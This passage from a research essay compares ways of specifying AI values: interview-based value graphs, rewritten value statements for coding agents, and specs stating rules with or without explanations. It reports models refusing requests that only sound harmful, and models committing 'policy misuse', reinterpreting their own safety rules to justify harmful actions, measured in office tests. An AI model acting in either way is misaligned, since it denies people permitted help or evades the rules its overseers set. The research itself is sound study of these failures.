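| Outcomes | 173 words | 561,063 |
| Character | 175 words | 566,676 |

The original wording improved the score by about 21,700 points over having no values. The version written as rules kept only 43% of that gain and the version written as outcomes kept 50%, both statistically significant declines. The character version kept 76%, which was not a significant decline. Rewording an opposite statement, about conservation, in the same three ways produced no significant change.

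All the rewrites were longer than the original, so the style may not be the whole explanation. Length alone probably did little, because the agent scored almost the same with an irrelevant text about as long as the original as it did with no values at all. The scores measure programming, not morality, and the agent read the statements in its instructions instead of learning them in training. The effect still matters for a method in which a chatbot drafts the wording of every card. A simple check would be for several people to write each card from scratch using the same interview, then to train or instruct a model with each version and compare its replies.

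### More contexts or general principles

If values carry over only partly, a developer can ask people about many more contexts, or write down general principles and rely on the model to apply them.

Klingefjord and colleagues favour a detailed alignment target. They argue that vague principles already cause trouble, as when models promote diversity where it is inappropriate or refuse requests that only sound harmful. They admit that a developer could tell a model to be wise and rely on what it already knows about wisdom ("This could work!"), but they object that nobody could then tell what the model's values were or ensure they were the best available rather than average. With a graph, a user could trace a reply back to a value and to the people who supplied it. Each value also applies only within its context, so a model would be less likely to push one value too far.

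Edelman and colleagues add the example of a chatbot instructed to be helpful. If a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, being helpful could mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without the answers. Adding "but be safe" to its instructions might make it refuse to give any medical advice. They argue that knowing how a system behaves under two principles doesn't tell a developer how it will behave under three. This is the same objection Kagan raises against additive weights, applied to instructions.

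The difficulty is that there are always more contexts to test. To illustrate, suppose there are a million contexts, and that the second most common occurs half as often as the most common, the third most common occurs a third as often, and so on.

| Contexts covered, starting with the most common | Share of conversations | Cost at $500 per context |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | $50,000 |
| 1,000 | 52% | $500,000 |
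| 10,000 | 68% | $5 million |

The cost per context comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute's estimate for its planned larger graph. A large developer could afford the last row, but its contexts would still miss nearly a third of conversations, probably including many of the strangest and most dangerous. Transfer could make the approach practical. If a value gathered in one context also held in nine similar ones, 1,000 contexts might cover as much as 10,000 would without it.

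A larger graph wouldn't remove the need for the model's judgment either, because software would still have to decide, without a vote, which context a conversation belongs to.

The argument for general principles is that a model that understands the reason for a rule can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't cover. According to Li and colleagues, this idea partly explains why Anthropic's constitution for Claude differs from OpenAI's Model Spec, which relies more on explicit rules. The opposite view is that explicit rules cover more cases, while values are too vague to constrain a model in new ones.

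Li and colleagues tested both views with three specs built on the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one split the rules into many subrules that were together as long as the explanations. Both longer specs reduced harmful actions in the office tests. The explanations did more than the subrules to prevent what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify something harmful.

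| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

This is the best evidence here for general principles, but it covers only one kind of temptation, and the spec with explanations still included its five rules. Nobody tested explanations without rules, or subrules based on what people said about real contexts.

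The coding agents provide a little evidence that making a value more specific doesn't reliably improve it, at least when an agent does the rewriting. When Liang and colleagues let agents revise their own value statements, most statements grew several times longer and became highly specific to the task. The agents that started with openness then did worse than those whose statement stayed fixed, while the ones that started with conservation did better.

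For now, explained principles look like the better default, with interviews used only in contexts where people reject what the principles recommend. A direct comparison could overturn this. Researchers would train two copies of one model, using the same number of interviews and the same amount of training text. One copy would learn values from 1,000 contexts. The other would learn a dozen principles, with reasons, drawn from interviews with a similar group of people. Both would then answer several hundred real messages, some similar to the 1,000 contexts and some unlike any of them. People in the situations the messages describe would compare the replies without knowing which copy wrote them, and could call them equally good.

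If the copy trained on contexts won even on the distant messages, or kept improving as the researchers went from 100 contexts to 1,000, gathering more contexts would be worth the money. If it won on the close messages but lost on the distant ones, principles would be the safer choice for anything unfamiliar. The researchers should also reword the principles and repeat the test with a different base model. If the replies changed a lot, the principles would not have been specific enough to determine them, and a win for one version would be weak evidence about the next.
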